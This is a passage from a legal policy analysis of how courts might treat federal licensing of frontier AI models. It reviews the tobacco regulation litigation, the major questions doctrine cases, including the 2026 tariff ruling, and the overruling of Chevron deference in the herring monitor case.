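Finally, the majority noted that the FDA was claiming control over a significant part of the American economy, including the power to shut it down. Courts in 2000 still applied Chevron deference, which treated ambiguity in a statute as permission for the agency to fill the gap. O'Connor wrote that a court should hesitate before assuming such permission in "extraordinary cases," and that Congress could not have meant to hand over a decision this large "in so cryptic a fashion." The Court later developed this passage into the major questions doctrine.

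Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, argued that cigarettes fit the literal definition, which the majority never denied. The officials who drafted the definition in 1938 had told Congress that it was deliberately broad. Breyer also thought that the Act let the FDA choose a remedy short of a ban, and that the later laws had not changed the agency's authority. One of them, from 1997, provided that it should not affect the question either way. The FDA lost despite having a respectable textual argument, four votes and a system of judicial deference in its favor.

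### What Congress changed

President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on June 22, 2009, nine years and three months after the Court's decision. The Congressional Research Service report *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes* (Redhead and Garvey, 2010) describes the Act as a response to that decision.

The new law dealt with the Court's objections. As the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* shows, it moved tobacco out of the drug and device provisions into a separate chapter and listed continued sales to adults among its purposes. It also replaced the old safety test. The FDA must now decide whether selling a new product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health," considering both smokers who might quit and non-smokers who might start. This is close to the population-wide comparison the Court refused to let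 the agency make in 2000.

Congress did most of the rulemaking for cigarettes itself. It ordered the FDA to republish the 1996 rule almost word for word, with a deadline that worked out to 270 days after the Act became law. It also declared in the statute that the reissued rule complied with all rulemaking procedures, so the FDA did not have to take comments again, and exempted the rule from the Congressional Review Act. The FDA published the rule on the day of the deadline, March 19, 2010, and GAO gives the effective date as June 22. If Congress wanted to license frontier models quickly, it could likewise put the text of the rule in the statute.

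The Act's new chapter applied at once to cigarettes, loose tobacco and smokeless tobacco. The Act also expressly delegated to the Secretary of Health and Human Services the power to extend the chapter to any other tobacco product that the Secretary "by regulation deems to be subject" to it. The Secretary has passed that power to the FDA, which can therefore cover a new product such as an e-cigarette through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, without having to show that it is a drug.

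The Tobacco Control Act defined a tobacco product as one "made or derived from tobacco," so the FDA could not bring products with nicotine from other sources under the Act until Congress amended it in March 2022. A licensing statute that defined frontier models only by training compute would have a similar gap, because the agency could not regulate a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

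### The deeming rule

The FDA took almost five years to use its new power on e-cigarettes, partly because it first tried to regulate them under its older authority. It had been blocking imported e-cigarettes as unapproved drugs and devices, and it defended that approach in court until December 2010, when the D.C. Circuit held in Sottera v. FDA that e-cigarettes sold without medical claims belonged under the 2009 Act. Congress had also set no deadline for deeming.

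FDA's proposed rule, *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2014), appeared on April 25. It covered e-cigarettes, pipe tobacco, hookah tobacco and cigars, but left open whether to exempt premium cigars. The final rule, FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016), appeared on May 10 and covered all cigars, as well as any future product that met the statutory definition. It took effect 90 days later, on August 8.

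From then on, e-cigarettes came under the Act's approval requirement. A tobacco product counts as new if it was not on the US market on February 15, 2007. The maker of a new product must show either that it is substantially equivalent to an older product or that selling it would protect public health. Hardly any e-cigarettes existed in 2007, so nearly all of them needed a full application. The industry estimated that gathering the data would cost from about $180,000 to more than $2 million, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Big Time Vapes, Incorporated v. Food & Drug Administration* (2020).

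The FDA did not immediately enforce this requirement for products already on sale. At first it allowed up to 36 months, and in 2017 it pushed the deadlines back to 2021 and 2022. Health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the agency had acted unlawfully and set an earlier deadline. Makers eventually had to apply by September 9, 2020. In the meantime e-cigarettes stayed on sale without approval, which made them "technically illegal" according to a commentary from Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, *Let's Not Forget That E-Cigarettes Are Technically Illegal in the U.S*.

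### Back in court

Nicopure Labs, which makes e-cigarette devices and liquids, sued on the day the FDA issued the rule, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit Upholds FDA's Deeming Rule* (2019). The company argued, among other things, that the FDA had exceeded its statutory authority, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. FDA* (2017). The court upheld the rule in July 2017, 14 months after publication.

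In its narrower appeal, Nicopure objected to how the FDA had applied premarket review and raised First Amendment objections to the bans on free samples and on unapproved claims that a product is safer. The D.C. Circuit rejected all of these objections on December 10, 2019. Justia's *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. FDA* (2019) summarizes the main holding that, because e-cigarettes are addictive and carry risks that scientists don't yet understand well, it was rational to make manufacturers show that a new one is consistent with public health before they sell it. Frontier AI developers would face much the same argument, since uncertainty about a model's dangers is a common reason for wanting to license it.

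The D.C. Circuit decided the Nicopure case 43 months after the FDA issued its final rule on e-cigarettes. The Supreme Court had struck down the 1996 rule after the same interval, so clear authority did not shorten the litigation. But courts had suspended most of the 1996 rule while that case continued, whereas the FDA's authority over e-cigarettes remained in force throughout the Nicopure case.

Other companies challenged the statute instead. Big Time Vapes, a small maker of e-cigarette liquids, argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its legislative power by letting the FDA choose which products to cover. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in June 2020. Congress only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the court found that it had done so by stating its public health aims, defining tobacco products and covering the main ones itself. Judge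 Smith, who wrote the opinion, noted that several Supreme Court justices wanted to reconsider this lenient test. The Court has kept the test so far and applied it again in 2025.

In *VDX Distro v. FDA*, another e-cigarette company invoked the major questions doctrine. The Fifth Circuit rejected the argument on June 24, 2026, because the doctrine protects against delegations that Congress did not clearly intend, and Congress plainly intended the one VDX was challenging. VDX's argument was in substance the one made in *Big Time Vapes*. The ruling is especially useful for judging an AI statute because it shows that an express delegation still held up two years after the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference.

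The FDA's main defeat was over premium cigars. Opponents of covering them had argued that people smoke these cigars less often than cigarettes, and so with less harm. The FDA replied in the final rule that commenters had not supplied data to support this. District judge Amit Mehta found in July 2022 that they had, and that the FDA had acted arbitrarily by disregarding the evidence. He vacated the rule for premium cigars in August 2023. In January 2025, the D.C. Circuit agreed on that point in *Cigar Association of America v. FDA* (Randolph, 2025), but told Mehta to hear from both sides on what counts as a premium cigar.

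Judge Mehta had needed a definition of a premium cigar because the FDA, which planned to regulate every cigar, had not included one in its rule. He borrowed an eight-part test that the agency had offered in a related case. A premium cigar must, for example, be handmade, have a whole-leaf wrapper and weigh more than six pounds per thousand. The FDA complained on appeal that this usurped its role, then asked the court to keep the definition because the agency had come to rely on it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia confirmed the definition in *Cigar Association of America v. FDA* on April 15, 2026, almost ten years after the rule.

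This loss was still much less serious than the one in 2000. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Rule Regulating Premium Cigars Swept Aside by Appeals Court* quotes the D.C. Circuit as saying that the FDA may seek to regulate premium cigars again. The agency would need a new rule with better reasons, but not a new statute.

### Where the years went

| Interval | Dates | Months | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cigarette restrictions** | | | |
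| Proposal to final rule | Aug 1995 to Aug 1996 | 12½ | rulemaking |
| Final rule to Supreme Court defeat | Aug 1996 to Mar 2000 | 43 | missing authority |
| Defeat to new statute | Mar 2000 to June 2009 | 111 | missing authority |
| Statute to reissued rule | June 2009 to Mar 2010 | 9 | rulemaking |
| Reissued rule to effective date | Mar to June 2010 | 3 | waiting period |
| **E-cigarettes** | | | |
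| Statute to proposal | June 2009 to Apr 2014 | 58 | rulemaking, after 18 months defending the old approach |
| Proposal to final rule | Apr 2014 to May 2016 | 24½ | rulemaking |
| Final rule to effective date | May to Aug 2016 | 3 | waiting period |
| Effective date to application deadline | Aug 2016 to Sept 2020 | 49 | delayed enforcement |

The cigarette restrictions took almost 15 years from first proposal to full effect, nearly 13 of them because the FDA lacked authority. For e-cigarettes, the FDA had a suitable statute from the start, but it still took seven years to put a rule into effect and more than eleven to require applications for products already on sale. Explicit authority prevented a repeat of the 2000 defeat, but the agency moved quickly only when it reissued the cigarette rule, for which Congress had supplied both the text and a deadline.

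The FDA might not have gained authority any sooner by going to Congress first in 1995, and its failed rule may have helped to put the issue on the agenda. The politics of tobacco also changed before Congress acted. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies accepted advertising limits in a settlement with the states. Philip Morris, the market leader, came to support the 2009 bill, and public opinion moved against smoking. The tobacco case is therefore a limited guide to AI legislation, which might pass much faster or never pass.

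The two rules also covered different products. Cigarettes were an established industry with a long legislative history, while e-cigarettes were new, so a court in 2000 might have found an FDA claim of authority over e-cigarettes less startling. The Supreme Court has since ended Chevron deference and strengthened the major questions doctrine. Congress also discouraged wider lessons, at least legal ones, by providing in the U.S. Code's *Subchapter IX—Tobacco Products* that the 2009 Act sets no precedent for any other industry.

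| Rule | Source of authority | Proposal to final rule | Final rule to first court ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 cigarette rule | general drug and device law of 1938 | 12½ months | 8 months | struck down in 2000 for lack of authority |
| 2016 deeming rule, e-cigarettes | express power to "deem," 2009 | 24½ months | 14 months | upheld in 2017 and 2019 |
| 2016 deeming rule, premium cigars | express power to "deem," 2009 | 24½ months | 74 months (first ruling on whether to cover them) | vacated in 2023 for poor reasoning; FDA may try again |

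## Power plants and tariffs: the major questions doctrine

In the tobacco case, the Supreme Court hesitated to read large powers into vague words. It made that caution a requirement in June 2022, when it ruled on the Clean Power Plan, an Obama administration rule on carbon dioxide from power plants. The ruling was the Court's first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine" (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

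The EPA lost the power plant case because of the method it chose, although its rule had looked legally safer than the FDA's tobacco rule. The EPA had regulated power plants for decades, and the Court had already accepted that it could limit their carbon dioxide.

### The Clean Power Plan

The rule relied on Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act, which covers existing plants' emissions of pollutants that the Act's other main programs do not regulate. The EPA must base each limit on the "best system of emission reduction" that has been adequately demonstrated, after considering costs and energy needs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) that the agency had used the section only a handful of times since 1970, for pollutants such as acid mist from sulfuric acid plants. Each time, it had based the limit on equipment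 or practices that a plant could adopt on site.

The EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan in June 2014 and published the final rule 16 months later, on October 23, 2015. That is about the usual time for a significant rule, even though the EPA received more than four million comments. The agency considered making coal plants burn fuel more efficiently but found that this would achieve little. It therefore also counted a shift in generation from coal to natural gas, and from both to wind and solar, as part of the "best system." The limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without generating less electricity, investing in cleaner power or buying emission credits. The EPA projected that coal's share of US electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% in 2030.

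Dozens of challengers, including 27 states, sued on the day of publication. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the rule in January 2016, but the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend it on February 9, without giving reasons. No court had yet ruled on whether the rule was lawful. Justice Kagan later wrote that the Court had never before suspended a regulation while a lower court was still reviewing it. Justice Scalia, one of the five, died four days after the vote. If the Court had voted a week later, it would probably have split 4–4 and left the rule in force.

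The D.C. Circuit heard the case that September but had not decided it when President Trump took office and asked the judges to wait. In 2019 the EPA repealed the plan, concluding that the plan exceeded the agency's authority, and issued a much weaker replacement. The D.C. Circuit threw out both the repeal and the replacement on January 19, 2021, the day before President Biden's inauguration. Biden's EPA said it would write a new rule rather than revive the original plan. The Supreme Court took the case anyway, because the government still defended the approach and could have used it again. On June 30, 2022, it held 6–3 that the EPA had lacked the authority to adopt the original plan.

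Settling the question of legal authority took almost seven years (80 months) from the final rule and eight years from the proposal. In practice, the rule never took effect. Two changes of administration caused much of the delay, and the legal question was not unusually slow to argue. But elections are an especially large risk for a rule with debatable authority, because a stay can block it until a president who opposes it takes office.

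### What makes a question major

Under *West Virginia*, a court first asks whether the agency is claiming an extraordinary power. If it is, the agency must show "clear congressional authorization," not just a plausible reading of the statute. Roberts gave no formal test for the first step but relied on several features of the Clean Power Plan.

One was its economic and political significance. The EPA's modeling projected billions of dollars in compliance costs, the closure of dozens of coal plants and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. Roberts also quoted a fact sheet in which the White House promised an "aggressive transformation" of the energy industry. No dollar threshold exists, and the law firm Venable (2026) lists the meaning of "vast economic and political significance" among the questions the Court has left open.

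The power the EPA claimed was also new. The government cited a 2005 mercury rule that let plants trade emission credits, but the EPA had based that rule's limits on equipment that plants could install. Roberts saw the Clean Power Plan as different, because in it the agency decided how much electricity should come from coal. The government replied that the Act's references to cost and energy needs would keep the EPA from going too far. Roberts thought this made matters worse, because the EPA alone would decide how high energy prices could go before they became unreasonable.

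The EPA had found this power in an old and little-used provision, which Roberts called a "backwater" of the Act. The agency also seemed to lack the necessary expertise. It had told Congress in a budget request that understanding trends in electricity transmission and storage required skills it had not traditionally needed. An agency that plans to license AI will probably have to ask Congress for money to hire specialists, and challengers could quote that request as evidence that the agency lacks expertise.

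Finally, Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programs, including a 2009 cap-and-trade bill for carbon emissions. In the tobacco case, the Court had said it was not relying on failed bills, but Roberts said it could not ignore these. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, said courts use failed bills to help decide whether a question is major, not to interpret the statute. Kagan replied in dissent that a later Congress's refusal to act is no evidence of what an earlier one meant. Under the majority's approach, each AI licensing bill that fails makes it slightly harder for an agency to license AI without new legislation.

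Gorsuch also suggested that a rule is more likely to raise a major question if it intrudes on an area that states traditionally regulate, such as electric utilities.

### What counts as clear authorization

The EPA's best textual argument was that shifting generation to cleaner plants is a "system" that reduces emissions. Roberts agreed that it fit the dictionary definition but called the word, without context, "an empty vessel." When Congress wanted to allow emissions trading elsewhere in the Clean Air Act, it said so. The acid rain program, for example, sets a cap in the statute and lets companies trade allowances to meet it. Section 111(d) has no such language, even though Congress last revised the section's key definition in the 1990 law that created the acid rain program.

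Gorsuch's concurrence gives courts the fullest guidance on what to look for. In his view, judges should read the provision within the whole statute and be wary of vague or minor clauses. They should also consider the statute's age, whether Congress wrote it for the problem at hand, how the agency has read it in the past, and whether the new rule fits the agency's mission. Only one other justice joined the concurrence, so lower courts do not have to follow it.

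Several of these clues also help courts decide whether a question is major in the first place. The same weakness, such as an old statute, can therefore count against an agency twice. A Cato Institute article, *West Virginia v. EPA*, criticizes Roberts for spending too little time on the statute and giving lower courts little guidance. An agency's lawyers can identify a rule's risky features but can't calculate how many a court will tolerate.

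### Evictions, vaccines and student loans

The Clean Power Plan took unusually long to reach a final ruling. Three emergency measures from the Covid-19 pandemic reached the Supreme Court much faster, and the Court ruled against all three 6–3.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first banned many evictions in September 2020, under a 1944 law that lets it take measures "necessary" to stop disease from spreading. Congress extended the ban only once. The Court ended it on August 26, 2021, nearly 12 months after the first order and 23 days after the agency issued a new version.

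On November 5, 2021, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested weekly. The rule covered 84 million people. The Supreme Court suspended it 69 days later, noting that OSHA had never adopted such a broad public health measure in its half century. On the same day, in Biden v. Missouri, the Court let a separate vaccine rule for hospital staff take effect. Health officials had long set conditions to protect patients in the hospitals they fund, so the justices saw that rule as a normal use of an existing power. Both rules were published on the same day and addressed the same emergency, so each agency's past use of its statute seems to have mattered more than the urgency of the problem.

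The Biden administration announced in August 2022 that it would cancel about $430 billion in student debt. It relied on a 2003 law that lets the education secretary "waive or modify" loan rules in a national emergency. An appeals court blocked the plan before any borrower benefited, and the Supreme Court ruled against it on June 30, 2023, ten months after the announcement.

### Two other readings of the doctrine

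Justice Kagan, joined in dissent by Justices Breyer and Sotomayor, argued in *West Virginia* that the majority invented a special rule to avoid the text. Congress told the EPA to find the "best system," and Kagan thought that shifting generation plainly was one. Other sections of the Act limit the agency to "technology." In 1977 Congress required a "technological" system for new plants but left that word out for existing ones. Kagan considered "system" broad and thought Roberts was wrong to treat it as vague.

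Kagan also disagreed with the majority's reading of the earlier cases. In her view, each involved an agency that had acted outside its field and interpreted its statute in a way that conflicted with the rest of the law, as the FDA did with tobacco. The EPA, by contrast, was regulating air pollution from power plants, and the majority had not identified any other provision that the plan would undermine.

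Kagan also disputed that the plan was a major change. The power industry met the plan's national emissions target without being required to, mostly by shifting generation as the EPA had proposed. The trillion-dollar loss of economic output that Roberts cited was a few tenths of one percent of total output.

The dissent argues more broadly that Congress delegates in general terms because it can't predict new problems or keep up with technical change. This argument is especially strong for AI. The majority answers that such a delegation must at least be clear. Under *West Virginia*, Congress can write a flexible AI law, but it must make clear that the flexibility extends to licensing.

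Justice Barrett joined the majority in *West Virginia* but has since offered a milder account of the doctrine. In her concurrence in the student loan case, she imagines a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells the sitter to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Read literally, the instruction could cover the trip, but most people would say the babysitter had gone too far. They would see the trip differently if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter.

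On this view, a court reads a grant of power in context and with common sense, and expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. Gorsuch sees the doctrine as a clear-statement rule, under which a court may reject even the most natural reading of a statute if Congress has not spoken plainly enough. Barrett doubts that judges have the authority to add a new rule of that kind. The two have so far reached the same results, but they could disagree about a statute that implies a power without stating it.

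### The tariff case

The Court returned to the doctrine in 2026, in a case about the President's own powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. Among other things, it lets him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In February 2025, President Trump used the Act to put tariffs on most goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing drug trafficking. In April he added tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, citing trade deficits.

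The orders needed no proposal or comment period, and the lawsuits moved almost as quickly. Five small businesses sued in the Court of International Trade in mid-April. The toy maker Learning Resources and a related company sued in Washington on April 22, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Both courts ruled against the tariffs in late May. The two toy companies asked the Supreme Court to take their case in June, before the court of appeals had ruled. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, ruled against the government in the other case on August 29. The Supreme Court agreed in September to hear both cases, heard them on November 5 and decided them on February 20, 2026, about ten months after the first suit and twelve and a half months after the first tariff orders.

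The tariffs stayed in force during the litigation because the lower courts put their rulings on hold. The government collected more than $200 billion from them in that time, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Supreme Court, by contrast, suspended the Clean Power Plan before anyone had to comply.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but cannot tax it. The majority also noted that IEEPA covers exports as well as imports,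 and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett noted that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century, and that other tariff laws set strict limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for up to 150 days. They also cited the government's own brief, which said that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and that related trade deals could be worth $15 trillion, far more than was at stake in the earlier cases.

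Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Kagan pointed out that IEEPA's nine verbs and eleven objects combine into 99 possible powers, and that apart from the one in dispute, none involves raising revenue. Gorsuch replied that this reasoning was the major questions doctrine in all but name, but Kagan denied that she had adopted the doctrine.

Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. They thought the power to regulate imports included tariffs, and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Thomas added in a separate opinion that Congress may hand most of its powers, including the power to regulate imports, to the President without limit.

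#### Emergencies and foreign affairs

The government argued that courts should read emergency laws generously because Congress writes them for events it cannot foresee. Roberts rejected this argument, as he had rejected almost the same one in the student loan case. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including one that dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Under his reasoning, a serious AI incident would not give an agency authority that the statute lacks, though it might excuse the agency from taking comments before it issues a rule.

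Roberts's answer on foreign affairs was narrower. He acknowledged that the President has some independent power over foreign policy and that Congress may intend to give him wide discretion there, but said tariffs were different because the Constitution assigns them to Congress alone in peacetime. He did not decide how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs, and this part of the opinion had only three votes. Courts could therefore still show some leniency toward a control on sending model weights abroad.

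The ruling also leaves open whether the President could use IEEPA on AI. The majority declined to say what else "regulate" covers, and the Act expressly allows the President to use "licenses." A licensing requirement would not be a tax, so it would avoid the main objection to the tariffs, though not necessarily the others.

#### Is the doctrine weaker now?

Commentators disagree about how the decision affects the doctrine. Lawfare describes a three-way split over how the doctrine applied to IEEPA. *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026), a law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, counts four separate opinions that embrace the doctrine in different ways. The Regulatory Review's article concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

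That conclusion is reasonable for cases about trade and foreign policy, where the doctrine did not get a majority, but less convincing for domestic rules. All three dissenters in the tariff case had joined *West Virginia*, and they disagreed with Roberts about tariffs and foreign affairs. None of the six justices who supported the doctrine in 2022 rejected it in 2026. The three justices skeptical of the doctrine can also vote against an agency on ordinary statutory interpretation, as they did in the tariff case.

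### Lower courts in 2025 and 2026

In the tariff litigation, the Court of International Trade treated the doctrine as one reason to read IEEPA narrowly. The Federal Circuit then ruled 7–4 against the tariffs. The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* reports that the majority raised serious concerns under the doctrine because the tariffs had no time limit and covered so many countries. Four of the seven judges in the majority went further and said that IEEPA allows no tariffs at all, as the Supreme Court later held. Judge Taranto, writing for the four dissenters, called IEEPA an "eyes-open" grant of broad emergency power.

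Four months after the tariff ruling, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in VDX Distro, an e-cigarette case, because Congress had expressly given the FDA the power it was using. These cases are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the pattern in Supreme Court decisions. The Court uses the doctrine to reject powers that an agency or President infers from general words, but the doctrine has little effect on powers that Congress has named.

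In the table below, the first court ruling is the earliest in the litigation that reached the Supreme Court, even if it only concerned a stay.

| Action | Source of authority | Proposal to final rule | Final action to first court ruling | Final action to Supreme Court ruling on authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Power Plan | general clean air provision, 1970 | 16 months | 3 months | 80 months | no authority; never took effect |
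| Eviction ban | general disease-control law, 1944 | no proposal | 8 months | 12 months | ended |
| Workplace vaccine rule | general workplace safety law, 1970 | no proposal | 1 day | 2 months | suspended, then withdrawn |
| Student loan cancellation | emergency loan law, 2003 | no proposal | 2 months | 10 months | no authority; never took effect |
| IEEPA tariffs | emergency economic powers law, 1977 | no proposal | 4 months | 12½ months | no authority; in force until the ruling |

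### Two imagined AI licensing rules

Suppose the Commerce Department requires a license to train any model with more than 10^26 operations. In one version, it relies on an imaginary 1970s law that lets the secretary issue rules "necessary to protect commerce from dangerous products." In the other, Congress has passed a law that forbids training above that threshold without a license from the secretary, who may change the threshold by regulation.

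| Factor | General law from the 1970s | Law that names AI licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and political significance | high | high |
| Novelty of the power | no earlier license for software or computing | new, but Congress created it |
| Age and focus of the law | decades older than the technology | written for this problem |
| Action by Congress | earlier licensing bills failed | Congress passed one |
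| Agency expertise | open to dispute | Congress chose the agency |
| Words that authorize a license | "necessary," "dangerous products" | the license itself |

The rule based on the general law would very likely lose in court. Commerce could argue that only a handful of companies train models this large, whereas the OSHA vaccine rule covered 84 million workers. That might make the rule seem less economically significant, although delaying a leading model by a few months could cost its developer a lot of money. But courts also consider how far the power an agency claims could reach. If frontier models count as "dangerous products," Commerce could lower the threshold next year or license ordinary software. A promise not to do so would probably help no more than the EPA's assurance that it would not push electricity prices too high.

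Commerce would have a better chance under Kagan's approach, since Congress may well have chosen broad words to deal with dangers it could not foresee. But the tariff case suggests Kagan would compare the license with the secretary's other powers under the same law. If those were limited to recalls and warning labels, a ban on making a product without permission would look unusual beside them.

The rule based on the new law would still concern a major question, but the agency could point to the clear authorization the doctrine requires. Challengers would have to argue about the details, and two older cases show where they might succeed. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the EPA had read a permit requirement for large polluters in a way that could have covered millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings. To keep the program manageable, it replaced the statute's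 numerical thresholds with higher ones. The Court held that the agency could not rewrite them. An AI law that sets a compute threshold should therefore also let the secretary adjust it.

In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Court limited the grounds for revoking a license. The Attorney General could revoke a doctor's registration to prescribe controlled drugs if it was "inconsistent with the public interest," and claimed that this covered doctors who prescribed them for assisted suicide where it was legal. The Court held that those words did not give him such a broad power. If an AI law let the secretary deny a license in the "public interest," the secretary could probably use that power against a model that helps people build weapons. Using it to settle a separate national dispute, such as what political views a chatbot may express, would be much riskier.

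Barrett and Gorsuch would be most likely to disagree about a law between these two, for example one that tells Commerce to "ensure the safety of frontier AI models" but never mentions licenses. Barrett might accept a licensing rule if other parts of the law suggested that Congress intended one, such as a deadline for reviewing models before release or a budget for examiners. Gorsuch would probably want Congress to have written the word "license."

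## Fishing monitors: the end of Chevron deference

Even a law that contains the word "license" would leave smaller questions open, such as which models need a license. For 40 years, courts usually let the agency resolve such ambiguities, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that deference on June 28, 2024, in a dispute over who pays for the monitors on herring boats.

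### The herring rule

The rule came from the National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976, regional councils write plans for managing fisheries, and the service approves them and issues the regulations. A plan may require boats to carry observers, who collect data on the catch. The Act expressly requires three groups to pay for their observers: foreign boats, boats in certain quota programs and boats in the North Pacific. It does not specify who pays for observers on Atlantic herring boats, where the government had once covered the full cost.

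The service proposed the new rule in November 2018 and published the final version on February 7, 2020. The rule's target was to have a monitor on half of all herring trips. Owners had to pay for the monitor on a selected trip if the government did not supply one. The service estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20%. The service waived the requirement for trips expected to land less than 50 metric tons.

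Two groups of fishing companies sued, one in Washington and one in Rhode Island. They argued that Congress had listed the boats that must pay and had left theirs out. The government relied on two other parts of the Act, one that allows any measure "necessary and appropriate" for managing a fishery and one that penalizes owners who fail to pay for observers.

The government won in all four lower courts. In June 2021 the district court in Washington held that the Act authorized the rule, and added that it would have deferred to the service if the Act had been unclear. In August 2022 the D.C. Circuit found the Act unclear and deferred to the service by a 2–1 vote. The district court in the Rhode Island case also deferred. The First Circuit upheld the rule in 2023 without deciding whether the Act clearly authorized it or the service had reasonably interpreted an unclear Act.

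The Supreme Court took both cases but agreed to consider only whether to overrule or clarify Chevron. It overruled Chevron 6–3 and sent the cases back without deciding whether the herring rule was lawful. (Justice Jackson took no part in one of the two cases, so the vote in that one was 6–2.)

The rule's first test without deference came in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. On July 15, 2025, Judge William Smith read the Act independently and upheld the rule again. He reasoned that businesses normally pay to comply with regulations, and that the penalty for not paying observers would make little sense if owners never had to pay them. He also held that "necessary and appropriate" gave the service wide discretion, which it had used reasonably.

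The fishermen's lawyers announced an appeal in September, in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *After Ending Chevron Deference, NCLA Asks First Circuit to Reel in Illegal Fishery Monitoring Rule* (2025). They argue that a statute's silence gives an agency no power. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Washington case is on hold, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026). The lawsuits never suspended the rule, but the service stopped the industry-funded monitoring in April 2023 because it lacked the money for its share of the costs.

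| Rule | Source of authority | Proposal to final rule | Final rule to first court ruling | Final rule to Supreme Court ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herring monitors | fisheries law of 1976, silent on who pays | 15 months | 16 months | 53 months | upheld again in 2025; appeal pending |

### From two steps to one best reading

Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984) was a case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources." The EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source instead of counting each piece of equipment separately, so a company could install new equipment without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading and set out a two-step test for reviewing an agency's interpretation of a statute.

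At step one, a court used the normal tools of interpretation, such as the text and its context, to see whether Congress had directly answered the question. If it had, the court applied that answer regardless of the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court went on to step two and had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another.

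The U.S. Supreme Court rejected *Chevron*'s step two in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts wrote of a statutory reading that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." A court must now use all its tools to find the single best reading of a statute, and an agency loses if its reading is different.

Judges may still consider an agency's interpretation of a statute, but they must reject it if it doesn't persuade them. Under Skidmore v. Swift (1944), its weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. An interpretation can be especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept it since.

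Roberts based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law." The Act requires deference to agencies on facts and policy but includes no similar instruction for legal questions. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the Act sets no standard for reviewing an agency's reading of a statute, and that a court still decides a question of law when it checks whether that reading is reasonable.

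The majority based its decision on a statute, so Congress could presumably restore deference in a particular law, including one on AI. Justice Thomas wrote separately that Chevron also violated the Constitution, and developers could use his argument to challenge such a provision.

### What agencies keep

The majority left past decisions in place. If a court upheld a specific agency action under Chevron, that holding still stands, and a challenger needs more than the court's reliance on Chevron to overturn it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) notes that courts disagree over whether this protection covers only the particular rule or also the interpretation behind it, and that it may not apply to appeals court precedents at all. This matters little for a new AI licensing statute, which would have no earlier holdings to protect it.

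Deference on facts and policy is more useful. If Commerce found that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are much better at helping people design pathogens, a court would ask whether the evidence supports that finding and whether the agency explained its choice, but would not investigate AI capabilities itself. The judge would still decide the limits of what the statute allows.

Congress can also give an agency discretion over a statute's meaning, and Roberts described several ways to do this. The statute can expressly delegate the power to define a term, let the agency "fill up the details" of a program, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." The court then identifies the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency made a reasoned decision within them.

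One of Roberts's examples of express delegation is close to what an AI law might need. A nuclear safety statute requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate." Congress set the general standard and left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide which hazards meet it.

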